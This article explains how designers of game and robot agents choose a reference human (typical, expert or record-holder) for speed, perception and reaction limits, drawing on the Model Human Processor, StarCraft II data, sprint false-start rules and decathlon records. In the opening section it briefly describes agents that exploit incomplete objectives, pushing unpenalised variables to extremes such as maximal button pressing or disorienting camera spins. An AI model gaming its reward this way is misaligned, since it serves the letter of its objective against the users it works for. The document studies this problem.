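# Choosing the reference human when setting behavioural limits for AI agents

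## What a human-based limit is and what its designer must choose

A human-based limit restricts an artificial agent's behaviour to what people can do. Game developers use such limits so that a computer-controlled opponent does not aim or click faster than any player could. The idea also comes up with robots that play football against people, automated cars, and programs that operate a computer for someone. People differ widely in speed and skill, so a designer who wants an agent to be "no faster than a human" must choose which human before setting a number. A typical person, an expert and the fastest person ever measured give different limits, and the choice affects whether the agent seems fair to an opponent, believable to a spectator or predictable to a partner.

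### Agents, policies and spare ability

An agent, in computer science, is a system that takes in observations from an environment (a game, a road, a desktop) and responds with actions. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Many of the agents that raise the problem of limits come from reinforcement learning, a class of training methods in which the designer also supplies a reward: a number, at each step, for how well things are going. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected total reward:

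$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here π is a policy, s and a are the situation and the action at step t, R is the reward, and E is an average over chance events. Optimisation is the search for the best policy. In practice, a training program repeatedly lets the agent act, adds up the reward and adjusts the policy to raise the total.

The formula has no term for effort. A person who presses a button quickly gets tired, makes mistakes and eventually cannot go any faster. If each press earns a point and carries no penalty, the agent's best policy is to press as fast as the hardware permits. The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* discusses a more general claim by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained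 variables to extreme values". The post reasonably adds that this is likely to hold when the system pushes some quantity to an unusual value, but less clearly holds when the quantity only has to reach a plausible one. For example, an agent that must press a button once in the next minute gains nothing from superhuman speed.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a formal model in which a user cares about several attributes of a world with limited resources, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. The paper gives conditions under which optimising this incomplete objective indefinitely drives the user's overall utility arbitrarily low. Inhuman play in games is a milder, related problem. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) describes trained agents in first-person games that shake the camera and spin on the spot, which would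 disorient or tire a human player. If the score doesn't account for dizziness, training gives the agents no incentive to avoid these movements.

### Ceilings, floors and the reference human

A behavioural limit restricts how an agent may perceive, decide or act, to keep it within human range. The reference human is the person, group or record from which the designer takes that limit. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) divides earlier work on human-like agents into two approaches. Some researchers write constraints or penalties by hand, and others train the agent on recordings of people. The second approach still involves a choice of reference human, since the reference is whoever happened to make the recordings.

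A limit can also be either a ceiling or a floor, and the phrase "human-level" does not distinguish the two. Under a ceiling, the agent may do no better than the reference, so it may not be faster or sharper-eyed than a person. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, cite a proposal for football between people and robots under which a robot should not run much faster than a human can. A floor requires the agent to do at least as well as the reference, for example by being as careful or reliable as a person.

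Much of the published writing on human-level AI is about the minimum ability a system must have. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI scale, as *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) restates it, requires a "competent" system to do at least as well as the median skilled adult. Neither definition sets an upper limit, for example on an agent's speed, so a designer who uses either reference human to set one needs to justify that choice separately.

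### Three references and one button

In an invented example, an agent plays a game in which each button press scores a point and nothing else counts. The designer has tested 1,000 people. Typical people manage 5 presses a second, experts manage 8, and the record is 12. The results form a distribution, which shows how often each value occurs in the group. A value's percentile is the percentage of the group that falls below it. Here, 5 presses a second is at the 50th percentile and 8 is at the 98th. Gamers usually express a player's rate of commands in actions per minute (APM), so the three figures correspond to 300, 480 and 720 APM.

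A typical reference sets the limit at the middle of a population, which caps the agent at 5. About 500 of the 1,000 people can outpace it, and an expert will beat it 8 points to 5 in every second of play. Nobody could complain about the agent's speed, but the designer would learn little from its defeat about how it compares with the best players.

An expert reference comes from the most skilled members of the population. In this example, it caps the agent at 8. At that limit the agent beats nearly everyone, though about 20 people in the sample can still match or outpace it.

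With an extreme reference, taken from the best performance ever recorded, the cap moves to 12 presses per second. No one in the sample can beat the agent, and the record-holder can at most match it. Because the agent gains from every press, it will press 12 times in every second of every game, whereas the record-holder may have managed that for only one second. In general, an optimised agent that gains from speed will spend its time at the ceiling, even if people reach that level only at their most extreme.

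The order of strictness reverses when the limit is a floor. Suppose the button now stops a machine when a warning lamp lights, and the designer measures how many warnings people catch. "At least as reliable as a typical person" is the easiest of the three floors to meet, and "at least as reliable as the best person ever tested" is the hardest. With ceilings, the typical reference restricted the agent most. A designer who chooses the extreme reference to be safe therefore sets the strictest limit if it is a floor, but the loosest if it is a ceiling.

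The extreme reference also has a statistical weakness. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) considers requiring a system to reach the best score in a human sample, and remarks that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. If another 1,000 people took the button test, somebody may well reach 13, while the middle of the distribution will hardly move.

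The middle is steadier, but it still depends on who is in the group. Burnell and colleagues propose a human baseline drawn from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The Levels of AGI scale counts only skilled adults. If "skilled" in the button game means the 20 or so people who reach 8 presses a second, the typical skilled person is an expert by everyone else's standard, and a limit set at the "typical" level rises from 5 to something above 8.

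### Three purposes, three different people

One reason to limit an agent is to make competition fair. Canaan and colleagues distinguish seven dimensions of fairness between people and machines. They start from a common view in sport that a contest is unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. They also note that contests between people usually regulate what players can perceive and physically do, through weight classes or bans on certain substances, and treat differences in knowledge, calculation or nerve as part of skill. On that view, a limit meant to ensure fairness should apply to the agent's perception and motor abilities, and the natural reference is the opponent, which means experts when the agent plays professionals. Capping the agent at 5 presses a second against people who manage 8 would make the match unfair to the agent.

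The case for using the extreme reference here too is decent for a single press, but much weaker for an agent that repeats the record all match. The reasoning is that sport does not slow down a gifted runner because others are slower, so an agent should be allowed to do what a human has done. Canaan and colleagues are more pessimistic than either position, and conclude that a completely fair contest would require an artificial system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. If they are right, a designer can remove particular advantages but cannot certify the whole match as fair.

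Believability, the degree to which observers take the agent for a human, instead requires both a ceiling and a floor around the reference human's performance. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, report that observers strongly associate pixel-perfect aim with bots, but that removing such precision often leaves an agent too weak to be believable. They put human diversity first among the obstacles to building human-like agents: a child, an elderly beginner and a professional all play differently, so it is unclear what playing "like a human" could mean. The right reference therefore depends on what observers expect. Eight presses a second would look suspicious among beginners but ordinary at a tournament. The spread matters as well as the level, because an agent that pressed exactly 5 times every second would look like a machine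 even though its rate was typical.

A third purpose is predictability, or how well a human partner can anticipate what the agent will do. Suppose two players score only when they press together. The human needs to know when the agent will press next, so the best reference is the kind of person the human is used to working with. For most partners that will be someone typical, but for a member of a practised team it may be an expert. Natural irregularity helps an agent pass for human, but it does harm here because each unexpected pause loses the players a point. An agent with a steady, slightly mechanical rhythm might therefore be the best teammate even if it is the least convincing as a human.

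### What else "human-level" leaves open

After choosing a purpose and a reference human, a designer must still choose the task on which to measure that person before setting a number. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons between AI and people depend strongly on the mix of tasks in a test and on the sample of people who took it, often a convenient group such as graduate students or crowdworkers. A limit on button presses also depends on the task. Someone who manages 8 presses a second with nothing else to do will manage fewer while also deciding which of four buttons to press, so a limit based on the simpler test is too generous for the full game.

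The designer must also choose which channels to limit. There are three, and each can be limited separately: perception, cognition (deciding) and movement. A reaction delay, the time between an event and the agent's first response to it, combines all three. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) separate them in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*. They train an agent to share the controls of a simulated lunar lander with a person it has never met, using 45 simulated partners that have human limits. Each partner has a processing delay centred between 80 and 110 milliseconds, a movement delay centred between 60 and 80, and a recovery period after each action centred between 120 and 150. A separate filter hides changes in speed and tilt that are too small for the partner to notice. The ranges come from research on human perception and movement.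 The researchers draw each partner's values uniformly at random from these ranges so that partners near the slow end are as common as partners in the middle, which is also a decision about which humans to represent.

The time window matters because very different behaviour can produce the same average. An agent limited to 300 actions per minute could do nothing for 50 seconds and then press 30 times a second for the remaining ten. Its average over the minute would match a typical person's, even though its rate in those ten seconds was more than double the human record. The best-known dispute about human limits, over DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, was largely about superhuman bursts of this kind.

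A similar question is which tools the human used. Many keyboards send repeated presses while a finger holds a key down, and a macro (a stored sequence of commands) can do more with one touch. If the record of 12 came from a tool-assisted human, meaning a person measured while using such aids, it is not evidence of what fingers can do unaided. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people in baseline studies the same tools as the AI systems they are compared with. For a limit, this rule must be reversed, so that the agent gets no more tools than its reference human had.

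Finally, the reference can be one person or many, and there are several ways to combine many people's results into one figure. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey of tests for language software, lists an average over several judges, a majority vote among them, and a separate expert score as an upper mark. A majority vote can be right more often than any of the judges who cast it, so it can produce a "human" score that none of them reached. Romero and colleagues would rather compare a system with the whole distribution of human performance than with a single point such as the average person or the expert.

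The designer of a ceiling must still decide how much of the distribution to allow. Lin doubts that human-likeness has a single boundary, since human behaviours overlap in clusters without any feature common to them all, and suggests first ruling out what is clearly not human. In the button game, that rules out 40 presses a second. It does not help much between 8 and 12, because real people have pressed that fast and the data has no gap to suggest where to draw the line.

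## Measurements of people: how much speed, perception and movement vary

Simmons and colleagues took some of the delays for their simulated partners from the Model Human Processor, a simplified description of how people process information. Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published it in 1983 to help engineers design computer systems. With a few numbers from the model, an engineer can estimate without running an experiment how long someone needs to notice a symbol and press a key. MIT's *Reading 9* (2017), a course text on interface design, describes the model as a summary of decades of psychology research and adds that its parts need not correspond to particular areas of the brain.

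### Fastman, Middleman and Slowman

The model treats a person as three processors. The perceptual processor turns light or sound into something the person recognises, the cognitive processor compares and decides, and the motor processor moves the muscles. A designer can limit the same three channels in an agent. Each processor has a cycle time, which is how long it takes to turn one input into one output. Card, Moran and Newell defined three versions of the model because measured cycle times vary a lot. Fastman has the best value for every processor, Slowman has the worst, and Middleman has a typical one.

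| | Fastman | Middleman | Slowman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual cycle | 50 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms |
| Cognitive cycle | 25 ms | 70 ms | 170 ms |
| Motor cycle | 30 ms | 70 ms | 100 ms |
| Simple reaction (sum) | 105 ms | 240 ms | 470 ms |

The bottom row covers the simplest possible task, which is to press the space bar whenever any symbol appears on a screen. This takes one cycle of each processor. Laboratory measurements of simple reactions range from about 100 to 400 ms, so the sums are roughly right.

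Anyone who turns to this table for an agent's minimum reaction delay has to choose a reference human straight away. Middleman is a typical reference and gives 240 ms. Fastman is the closest thing to an extreme reference and gives 105. There is no column for experts, although practice does shorten the cognitive cycle. The designer can also choose separately for each channel. An agent with Middleman's perception and decisions but Fastman's hands would have a delay of 100 + 70 + 30 = 200 ms. (Fastman himself is the best at everything simultaneously, which may not describe any actual person.)

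The right delay also depends on the decision. Checking whether a second symbol is identical to the first adds another cognitive cycle in the model, which raises Middleman's time to 310 ms. Checking whether two symbols are both letters rather than numbers takes him 450 ms. MIT also gives the Hick-Hyman law, under which the time for a practised choice grows with the logarithm of the number of equally likely options, so each doubling of the options adds the same amount of time. An agent with a fixed delay of 240 ms is therefore about as quick as a typical person at reacting to a flash of light, but much too quick at picking out an enemy among a dozen figures.

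According to MIT, cycle times vary with conditions as well as between individuals. The perceptual processor is faster for a bright stimulus than for a dim one, and the cognitive processor speeds up under load. Part of the gap between Fastman and Slowman therefore comes from conditions such as lighting, so the Fastman column doesn't simply describe the fastest people. To isolate the spread between people, a designer would need to measure many people under the same conditions, preferably those of the game or task in question.

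Even the typical values involve some judgement. *Are We Ready for a Cognitive Engineering?* (Card and Newell, 1981) used an earlier version of the model in which all three typical cycle times were 100 ms, making a simple reaction 300 ms. It gave the motor cycle a range of 70 to 360 ms. Two years later the range was 30 to 100 ms, so the former typical value had become the slowest. The typical reaction time also fell by 60 ms, presumably because the researchers had summarised the literature differently.

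Later users of the model add their own interpretation. Simmons and colleagues gave their partners 80 to 110 ms for processing, and support this by citing the model for a combined perceptual and cognitive cycle of about 110 ms. But the 1983 values for the perceptual and cognitive processors add up to 170 ms for Middleman and 75 ms for Fastman. The partners are meant to cover the range of reaction speeds among real players, yet most would perceive and decide at close to Fastman's pace, apart from occasional long delays.

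Telegraphy provides a rare check on the Fastman estimates. Card and Newell used the perceptual cycle to calculate how fast someone could follow Morse code by ear, assuming that the listener cannot separate clicks less than one cycle apart. They calculated 25 words per minute for the typical listener and 50 for Fastman. A study from 1898 had reported 20 to 25 for very good railway telegraphers and gave 49 as the fastest known performance. Card and Newell cautioned that their upper figure did not guarantee that 50 was possible, "only that it would be surprising" if anyone were faster. By the early 1980s, however, the world record stood above 75 words per minute. The record-holder used newer equipment that produced tones instead of clicks, so the comparison isn't exact, but a similar calculation for tones gives an upper figure of only 47. A limit of 50 words per minute, justified as the fastest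 that human hearing allows, would have excluded a speed that a human has reached.

### Differences between people

Typing shows how far apart two people can be on an everyday skill. MIT lists 0.08 seconds per keystroke for the best typist, 0.28 for an average one and 1.20 for the worst, a fifteenfold difference between the ends. Most of that comes from practice. Time on a task falls as a power of the number of attempts:

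$$T_n = T_1\, n^{-\alpha}$$

Here T₁ is the time on the first attempt, Tₙ is the time on the nth, and α usually lies between 0.2 and 0.6. With α at 0.4, someone's hundredth attempt takes about 16% as long as their first, and their ten-thousandth about 2.5%. Improvement slows but never quite stops. This makes an extreme reference hard to set, because the record depends on how long people have been practising the task and how many people do.

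Games supply larger samples than psychology laboratories do. *Characterizing Human vs Machine Gameplay in StarCraft II*, by Peters, Esfandiari and West, analyses 45,834 recorded matches between people, sorted by the players' leagues. Players averaged 90 actions per minute. Stronger leagues had a higher average and a wider spread, and every league had a long tail of very fast players. "Expert" is therefore a less precise reference than "typical" in this game, because two experts are likely to differ in speed by more than two beginners do. The correlation between speed and skill rating was 0.65, so a strong player can still be fairly slow.

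At the top of the distribution, one player in the Platinum league, which is well below the highest, averaged 1,064 actions per minute, and two in the Master league averaged 704 and 691. In the two Master games, Peters and colleagues found the players switching between groups of buildings several times a second, which has little effect on the game. They note that actions at such short intervals are typical only of bots, which the game's licence terms forbid in ranked matches between people. A designer who took the maximum from this file of "human" matches would allow an agent nearly 12 times the average rate, based on a player who may have been using software.

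Perception varies too, although the differences are less conspicuous. According to Weber's law, the smallest change a person can notice is a constant proportion of the starting value. Simmons and colleagues cite ranges of 7 to 11% for changes in speed and 4.5 to 8% for changes in angle. If an object moves at 10 metres per second, the most sensitive observers in that range notice a change of 0.7 metres per second, while the least sensitive need a change of 1.1. The researchers couldn't apply the law literally, because it fails for very weak stimuli. Near a standstill, a fixed percentage is a tiny absolute amount, so the simulated partners would have had superhuman eyesight just as the spacecraft was about to land. The researchers therefore set a minimum below which a partner notices nothing.

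### Differences within one person

The same person, doing the same thing twice, also takes different amounts of time. Reaction times aren't symmetrical around their average. Nobody can respond much faster than their usual speed, but a moment's inattention can make a response much slower, so the distribution has a steep left side and a long right tail. Researchers commonly describe this shape with the ex-Gaussian distribution, which adds two random quantities together:

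$$T = G + E, \qquad G \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2), \qquad E \sim \text{Exponential}(\text{mean } \tau)$$

G follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. E is a delay that is usually short and occasionally long, with mean τ. The mean reaction time is μ + τ. A larger τ stretches the right tail but has little effect on the fastest responses.

Simmons and colleagues use a separate ex-Gaussian distribution for each phase of their partners' responses. They set τ at the equivalent of 30 ms for processing and for the recovery period after an action, because distraction affects thinking, but at only 10 ms for movement, which hardly varies once a person has decided.

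A hypothetical person with μ = 200, σ = 20 and τ = 50 ms has a mean reaction time of 250 ms and a median of 238 ms. The fastest 1% of her responses take less than about 170 ms, which is 68 ms below the median, and the slowest 1% take more than about 434 ms, which is 196 ms above it.

Now suppose that a designer, wanting to be generous, sets the human limit at 170 ms and declares anything faster to be inhuman. On any single response, this person has a 1% chance of breaking a limit taken from her own data. If her responses are independent, the chance that she breaks it at least once in 100 responses is

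$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

or 63%. In a game with 1,000 responses it is practically certain, and she would break the limit about ten times. To bring the risk over 100 responses down to 5%, the designer would have to move the limit to roughly 148 ms, a speed she reaches about once in 1,900 attempts. But few studies have that many trials from each person, so in practice the designer would be relying on the assumed shape of the curve, in the region where data is scarcest.

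Real responses are not fully independent. People warm up, get tired and lose concentration, so unusually fast responses may well come in clusters. Some games would then have several violations and others none, but the average number would stay the same, so clustering doesn't solve the problem with the limit.

### Speed against accuracy

A reaction time should be reported with an error rate, since people can respond faster if they accept more mistakes. MIT notes that for well-practised decisions, a constant amount of extra time can double the odds of being right. Two people with the same ability may therefore record quite different speeds because one is more cautious, and the same person can record a quite different speed by trying harder to be quick. A limit based on "the fastest human" should also take into account how often that person was wrong.

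Fitts's law makes this trade-off precise for pointing. One version gives the time T to reach a target of width S at distance D as

$$T = a + b \log_2\!\left(\frac{D}{S} + 1\right)$$

where a and b are constants that researchers fit to measurements. The logarithm, which they call the index of difficulty and count in bits, goes up when the target is further away or smaller.

The law follows from how people correct their movements. For each correction, the person sees where the hand is, decides on an adjustment and makes it. This takes one cycle of each processor, or about 240 ms for Middleman. Card and Newell cite a finding that each movement leaves about 7% of the remaining distance. If a button is 30 cm away and 2 cm wide, the first movement leaves the hand 2.1 cm from the centre, just outside the button, and the second leaves it about 0.15 cm away. Because every movement shrinks the distance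 by the same factor, the number of movements grows with the logarithm of the distance divided by the target's size.

For the same button and a mouse, D/S + 1 is 16, so the index of difficulty is 4 bits. MIT lists constants from several experiments. Those from a 1990 study of mouse selection, a = −0.1 and b = 0.2 seconds, give a predicted time of −0.1 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.7 seconds. If the button is half as wide, the index rises to almost 5 bits and the time to about 0.9 seconds. For the original button, the constants from a 1978 study give 1.2 seconds, and those from a 1986 study give 1.7. The experiments used different devices and methods of measurement, so the three times aren't estimates of the same quantity. Still, a designer who says that an agent's pointing "obeys Fitts's law" has specified how its speed should depend on the target but has left the speed itself open by a factor of more than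 two.

The law is still useful for setting limits, because it rules out inhuman movement that a reaction delay alone would allow. An agent that waits 240 ms and then lands on a one-pixel target as fast as on a large one has a human reaction time, but no person can move that way. Separate limits on top speed and accuracy wouldn't fully solve this if the agent could reach both limits at once.

### The tenth-of-a-second rule

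Sprinting has a limit set at the extreme of human reaction speed, and people disagree about it. A sprinter who guesses when the gun will fire can gain an advantage over those who wait for the sound, so officials use a fixed time to help them tell a lucky guess from a quick reaction. Under the 2026 to 2028 rules in Scottish Athletics' *Key Rules and Regulations* (2026), which include guidance from World Athletics, a certified start system sends a signal to the starter's headphones when any athlete's reaction time is below 0.100 seconds. The starter or an assistant recalls the race, and the starter examines the reaction times and other evidence to establish who, if anyone, was responsible.

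In World Athletics competitions, a single false start means disqualification. The Independent gives the usual justification for the 0.100-second limit, which is that science suggests the human body cannot react in less than a tenth of a second. That is a claim about every sprinter, past and future, and the measurements above don't support anything so strong. Fastman's simple reaction time of 105 ms is close to the limit, but it describes someone pressing a key when a symbol appears. A sprinter might react faster, because the starting signal is loud and perceptual cycles can fall below Fastman's 50 ms when a stimulus is intense enough, or slower, because a sprinter has to move much more than a finger. The model can give grounds for thinking a genuine start below 0.100 seconds is unlikely, but not for ruling one out.

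When a rule applies to thousands of starts, it isn't enough that a genuine start is unlikely to beat the limit. Suppose, for illustration, that one genuine start in 1,000 does. Over a championship with 100 sprint heats of eight runners, the chance of at least one such start is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 55%. The limit would then wrongly catch a runner who had reacted unusually fast.

The rules leave some room for judgement. They describe the system's evidence as a resource to help officials reach a correct decision, and the guidance says that officials should generally not charge a false start if the athlete's hands and feet never lost contact with the ground or the blocks. A referee who has doubts may let an athlete run "under protest" and decide afterwards, but not against a certified system's finding unless the system's information is obviously inaccurate. If an appeal succeeds only after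 the race, the athlete should get the chance to run alone and record a time. RunBlogRun (2023) notes that when the reaction time is close to 0.100 seconds, any movement may hardly be visible, so watching the athlete helps officials least in the cases where the number is most doubtful. A sprinter with a true reaction time of 0.098 seconds would have to argue that the system's measurement was wrong, when the actual error was the assumption that no one can react in under 0.100 seconds.

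The false-start rule may still be reasonable. A known threshold treats everybody alike, lets officials decide within seconds and removes most of the reward for guessing. Lowering it from 0.100 to 0.080 seconds would protect more genuine starts, but would also allow every guessed start between those two times.

Designers of agents can avoid part of this problem because they control what the agent receives. If they delay each observation by 100 ms, the agent cannot react to an event any sooner, although it may still predict the event and act early. People often do this when they return a serve or brake before a junction, and it is accepted outside race starts. Banning every action within 100 ms of an event would be stricter because it would also rule out anticipation.

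### What more data would settle

The invented person with the median of 238 ms shows how measurement can help a designer pick a number. In the table below, an agent always responds as soon as each limit allows.

| Minimum delay | Her own responses that are faster | Chance she breaks it in 100 responses | How often the agent is faster than her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 ms | 0.05% | 5% | 99.95% |
| 170 ms | 1% | 63% | 99% |
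| 238 ms | 50% | almost 100% | 50% |

With enough trials, a researcher could fill in such a table for any person or group, with error bars on every entry. This would be well worth doing because it would show that many proposed limits are indefensible on any view of fairness. For example, we can reject a reaction delay of 20 ms or two seconds without first deciding what counts as fair.

But the first and last columns of percentages always add up to 100. A limit that forbids almost none of her own responses also lets the agent beat her to almost every event, and one that gives her an even chance forbids half of her responses. Testing her for another year would make the percentages more exact but would not resolve this conflict. Adding more people makes it worse, because a delay that is typical for one person is the shortest another can manage.

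Which mistake matters more depends on what the limit is for. If a tournament uses it to accuse players of running software, a false accusation is serious, and 148 ms is arguably still too high. If it restrains a practice opponent, the human player loses little when the agent can't react as fast as she sometimes does, but a good deal when it beats her 99 times in 100. For that purpose 238 ms is the better choice, even though humans can react faster.

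## Why the best human score on every dimension adds up to a superhuman agent

A minimum reaction delay limits only one quantity, but most agents need several limits, for example on speed, accuracy and how much of a scene they can watch. A designer who wants to be generous may set each limit at the best value any person has reached. Because different people hold these records, an agent that performs at every limit at once is superhuman.

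### The box and its corner

Suppose accuracy now counts in the button game, so a correct press earns one point and a wrong press loses two. The table shows three invented players, followed by an agent whose designer took the speed limit from the fastest player and the accuracy limit from the most careful.

| | Presses per second | Wrong presses | Points per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful player | 6 | 1% | 5.82 |
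| Balanced player | 8 | 5% | 6.80 |
| Fast player | 12 | 20% | 4.80 |
| Agent | 12 | 1% | 11.64 |

The agent is no faster than the fast player and no more accurate than the careful player, but it scores 71% more than the best of the three players.

To put this generally, write a person's abilities as a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where higher is better, and let H be the set of lists that real people have. The record for ability i is Mᵢ, the largest value of xᵢ in H. Separate limits at the records define a box:

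$$B = \{x : x_i \le M_i \text{ for every } i\}$$

Everyone in H is inside the box, since nobody beats a record. But the corner M = (M₁, …, Mₙ) belongs to H only if one person holds every record. If the agent's score f rises with each ability, then

$$\max_{x \in B} f(x) = f(M) \ \ge\ \max_{x \in H} f(x)$$

and the two sides are equal only if such a person exists. From any other point in the box, the agent can improve at least one ability without breaking a limit, and this raises its score, so optimisation takes it to the corner. (Abilities that earn nothing are an exception. If wrong presses were free, the agent would have no reason to match the careful player's accuracy.)

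People occupy a smaller region of the box because some abilities conflict, as speed and precision do under Fitts's law, and others compete for the same hours of practice. Even without these conflicts, the corner with the best human score on every dimension would usually be empty, because it is very unlikely that one person would happen to excel at everything.

### How rare the combination is

If k abilities are independent, the chance of being in the top 1% on all of them is 0.01ᵏ. For five abilities that is one in 10¹⁰, which on average gives less than one person in today's world population, and for six it is one in 10¹². If the abilities are fully correlated, the same people are in the top 1% on all of them, so the chance stays at one in 100. The middle row below assumes normally distributed abilities with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair.

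| | Top 1% on five abilities | Top 1% on six abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1 trillion |
| Every pair correlated at 0.5 | about 1 in 13,000 | about 1 in 23,000 |
| Fully correlated | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Correlations of this size occur. In *The Influence of the ACTN3 R577X Genotype on Performance*, a pilot study of Brazilian decathletes, 100 metres results correlated at 0.38 with shot put results and 0.76 with 400 metres results. Real cases tend to lie between the extremes because general fitness, talent or practice helps with many tasks but doesn't determine any of them. If abilities conflict strongly enough, the chance can fall below the figure for independent abilities, even to zero.

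The one in 13,000 in the middle row is still a lot of people, but a limit at the record is much more demanding than one at the top 1%. If 1,000 people take five independent tests, the chance that the same person gets the best score on all five is one in 1,000⁴, or one in a trillion. Correlation between the tests makes this more likely, but the overlap between the best people on two tests still shrinks as the bar rises. At a correlation of 0.5, someone in the top half on one test has a 67% chance of being in the top half on another, while someone in the top 1% on one has only a 13% chance of being in the top 1% on another.

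It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from real trade-offs. Walker and Caddigan (2015), in *Performance trade offs and individual quality*, collected the personal bests of 611 male college athletes in the ten decathlon events and found positive correlations between all of them. After adjusting for general athletic quality, they found that most of the correlations were below 0.1. They argue that earlier evidence of trade-offs came from faulty methods, such as studying only top performers. This produces a negative correlation even between events that don't conflict, because an athlete who is weak in one event can reach a high total only by being strong in others.

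A designer who takes an expert reference from a top league could fall for the same illusion. Fast players there may seem worse at strategy only because slow players with poor strategy never got in. The argument about the corner holds either way, because it relies only on the fact that no one holds all the records.

### Why a person who is average in everything is also rare

Choosing the middle of each distribution instead of the top doesn't produce a typical person either. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) examined body measurements of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel, choosing ten that are useful in designing clothes. He counted men as approximately average on a measurement if they were within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a band that usually covers the middle 25 to 30%. He widened most of the bands slightly to fit how the data had been recorded, then applied the ten measurements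 one after another.

In Daniels's data, 1,055 men were of average height, and 302 of them were also average in chest circumference. Adding sleeve length left 143 men, crotch height 73, the vertical circumference of the trunk 28, hips 12, neck 6, waist 3 and thighs 2. Neither of the last two men was average in crotch length, so nobody passed all ten tests. Daniels's counts imply that if the measurements had been independent, the expected number of men left after nine steps would have been only about 0.05. Two were left because the measurements were correlated.

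Whether the count is exactly zero depends on the sample and the width of the band. Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues repeated the test in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design* (2022), using a band of 0.35 standard deviations. Three of 6,068 people in a US military database were average on all ten measurements, but none of 2,391 in a civilian one. The researchers extrapolate the military rate of 0.049% to 387 million people worldwide, but the correct figure for a population of 7.9 billion is about 3.9 million.

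Much wider bands also exclude many people. Moroney and Smith (1972), in *Empirical Reduction in Potential User Population*, took 13 measurements that matter in a cockpit, such as sitting height and reach, from 1,547 naval aviation personnel. They looked for people between the 5th and 95th percentiles on every measurement. This would exclude 10% of the group if the same people were outside the range each time, and about 75% (1 − 0.9¹³) if the measurements were independent. It actually excluded 52.6%. Cut-offs at the 3rd and 98th percentiles excluded 32.3%, compared with 5% under full correlation and about 49% under independence.

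A measurement tends to exclude fewer additional people when it correlates strongly with one already applied. Sitting height excluded 152 people. Seated eye height, which has a correlation of 0.93 with sitting height, excluded only 57 more. Reach, with a correlation of just 0.38, excluded another 110. About two thirds of those excluded were ordinary people who failed only one or two of the 13 measurements. A game administrator who set similar cut-offs on 13 measures of play, and treated anyone outside even one of them as a bot, could well accuse half the human players.

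An agent built to the average human score on every dimension will not overpower anyone. Few people match that profile on every measure, but nothing about it is beyond human ability. The agent may be too even to pass for a particular person, since most people have some marked strength or weakness. An agent built to the best human score on every dimension, however, has an advantage over everyone, because no one person matches all of those scores.

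### Ten world records in one decathlon

The decathlon lets us measure that advantage. Athletes compete in ten events over two days, and a scoring table converts each result into points. According to World Athletics' *Decathlon*, an athlete earns 1,000 points by running the 100 metres in 10.39 seconds or putting the shot 18.40 metres. Kevin Mayer of France has held the record total of 9,126 points since 2018.

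The statistics site Decathlon 2000 has scored each specialist's world record in the same way. The table combines figures from the site's *Current WR in each event compared to the best decathlon record* (2026) with Mayer's results from its *Men's decathlon world record progression* (2026).

| Event | Specialist's world record | Points for that record | Best result within a decathlon | Mayer in 2018 |
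|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 9.58 s | 1,202 | 10.12 s | 10.55 s |
| Long jump | 8.95 m | 1,312 | 8.51 m | 7.80 m |
| Shot put | 23.56 m | 1,323 | 19.17 m | 16.00 m |
| High jump | 2.45 m | 1,244 | 2.28 m | 2.05 m |
| 400 m | 43.03 s | 1,164 | 45.00 s | 48.42 s |
| 110 m hurdles | 12.75 s | 1,142 | 13.36 s | 13.75 s |
| Discus | 75.56 m | 1,416 | 57.70 m | 50.54 m |
| Pole vault | 6.31 m | 1,335 | 5.76 m | 5.45 m |
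| Javelin | 98.48 m | 1,331 | 79.80 m | 71.90 m |
| 1,500 m | 3:26.00 | 1,218 | 3:58.7 | 4:36.11 |
| Total points | | 12,687 | 10,684 | 9,126 |

An imaginary athlete with all ten world records would score 12,687 points, 39% more than Mayer. Part of that gap exists because specialists train for one event and arrive fresh. The fourth column removes most of this advantage by counting only results from decathlons. Its total is still 17% above Mayer's. The ten results belong to nine different men, and Mayer, the best all-round athlete on record, is not one of them. Five of the results come from decathlons that scored below 7,500 points overall.

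The 39% gap depends on the scoring table. Decathlon 2000's *Fair Decathlon Model. Part 1* gives the official points formula for running events as P = A(B − T)^C, where T is the time and A, B and C are constants for the event. It proposes different constants to balance the events better. New constants would change the size of the gap but could not close it, because any table that gives more points for better results will put the holder of all ten records first.

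The number of separate limits matters less than how closely related the dimensions are. *Predicting high‐performance decathlon career best* summarises an analysis in which the sprints, hurdles and long jump formed one group of events and the throws and pole vault another. Someone who is excellent at 100 metres is likely to be good at 400, so an agent allowed to match the best human in each would outperform any one person by relatively little. The gap would be much larger if the two events were a sprint and a throw.

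### A record that lasts an hour

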